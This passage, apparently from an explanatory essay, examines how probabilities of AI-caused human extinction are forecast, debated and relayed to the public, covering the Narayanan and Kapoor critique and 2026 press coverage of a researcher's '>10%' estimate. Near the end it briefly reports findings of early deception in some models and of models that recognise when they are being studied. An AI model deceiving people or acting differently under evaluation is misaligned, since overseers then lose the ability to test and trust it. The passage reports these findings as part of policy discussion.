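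Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to extinction forecasts made as academic work or to help companies, and they praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasons. They want governments to ignore surveys that only collect and average researchers' numbers. They think forecasts of measurable things, such as job losses or military spending on AI, can be useful for policy. They accept that better evidence could change their view of extinction forecasts, though they do not expect it.

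Kapoor and Narayanan's later work is consistent with this position. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies. In June 2026 they still described their newsletter's subject as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that controlling AI systems would be enough even if nobody had aligned them. Two members of the project, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also reviewed Carlsmith's report, and both have debated Kapoor in person or in writing. The disagreement has moved from whether anyone can know the probability to how AI will develop, where more evidence is likely to appear.

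### How the public heard "over 10 percent"

In September 2026, a figure of this kind reached far more people than any estimate built from a chain of steps had. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported him. In a post quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. MyJoyOnline reported that that post had been viewed 9.6 million times.

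Hubinger's post gave an event and a date, which made it more precise than most such statements. It did not give the steps that led to the number, so a sceptic could not tell whether she disagreed with Hubinger about the speed of progress, the difficulty of alignment or the chance of stopping a dangerous system.

The figure changed as journalists repeated it. Axios reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction, a phrase that would also fit a chance of one in a billion. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "more than 10 percent" to 10 percent and added the words "without proper safeguards", which make the figure conditional, like the product in Bengio's formula. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* was more careful, explaining that the figure was Hubinger's, not Anthropic's, and that he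 considered the risk from existing models low.

Newport treated the forecast as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. According to Axios, others took it for a blunder, or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, which was weeks away. Narayanan and Kapoor had described this problem in 2024, when they wrote that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. Their example was Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They would reserve that word for people whose figure was about a thousandth of hers or lower.

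Axios suggests that inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for great uncertainty, while outsiders hear a safety warning. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Unlike Hubinger, an engineer could base such a figure on tests and past crashes. But most people would still refuse to fly if the head of safety said she had no data and one in ten was her honest guess. In this respect, the public understood the number better than those who dismissed it as shorthand. The comparison is less helpful for governments, because a passenger can refuse to fly without restricting anyone else's freedom.

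Describing the risk in words instead of numbers did not work any better. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". He had earlier put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent. Readers can't tell from "meaningful" whether he had since raised, lowered or kept that figure.

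The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is meant to inform governments. The 2026 edition has 220 pages, draws on contributions from 100 experts and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Transformer's account contains no probability of extinction. It describes findings that other researchers can check, such as early signs of deception in some models, the use of AI in real cyberattacks, and the growing difficulty of testing models that recognise when someone is studying them. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, since a sceptical official can examine each finding without first accepting anyone's probability estimate. But the official would still have to judge how likely the findings make a catastrophe. Transformer asked Bengio whether researchers would solve the alignment problem before AI transforms the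 world, which is close to the question behind statement C in his chain. He answered "I really don't know" and gave no percentage this time, speaking for himself and not for the report.
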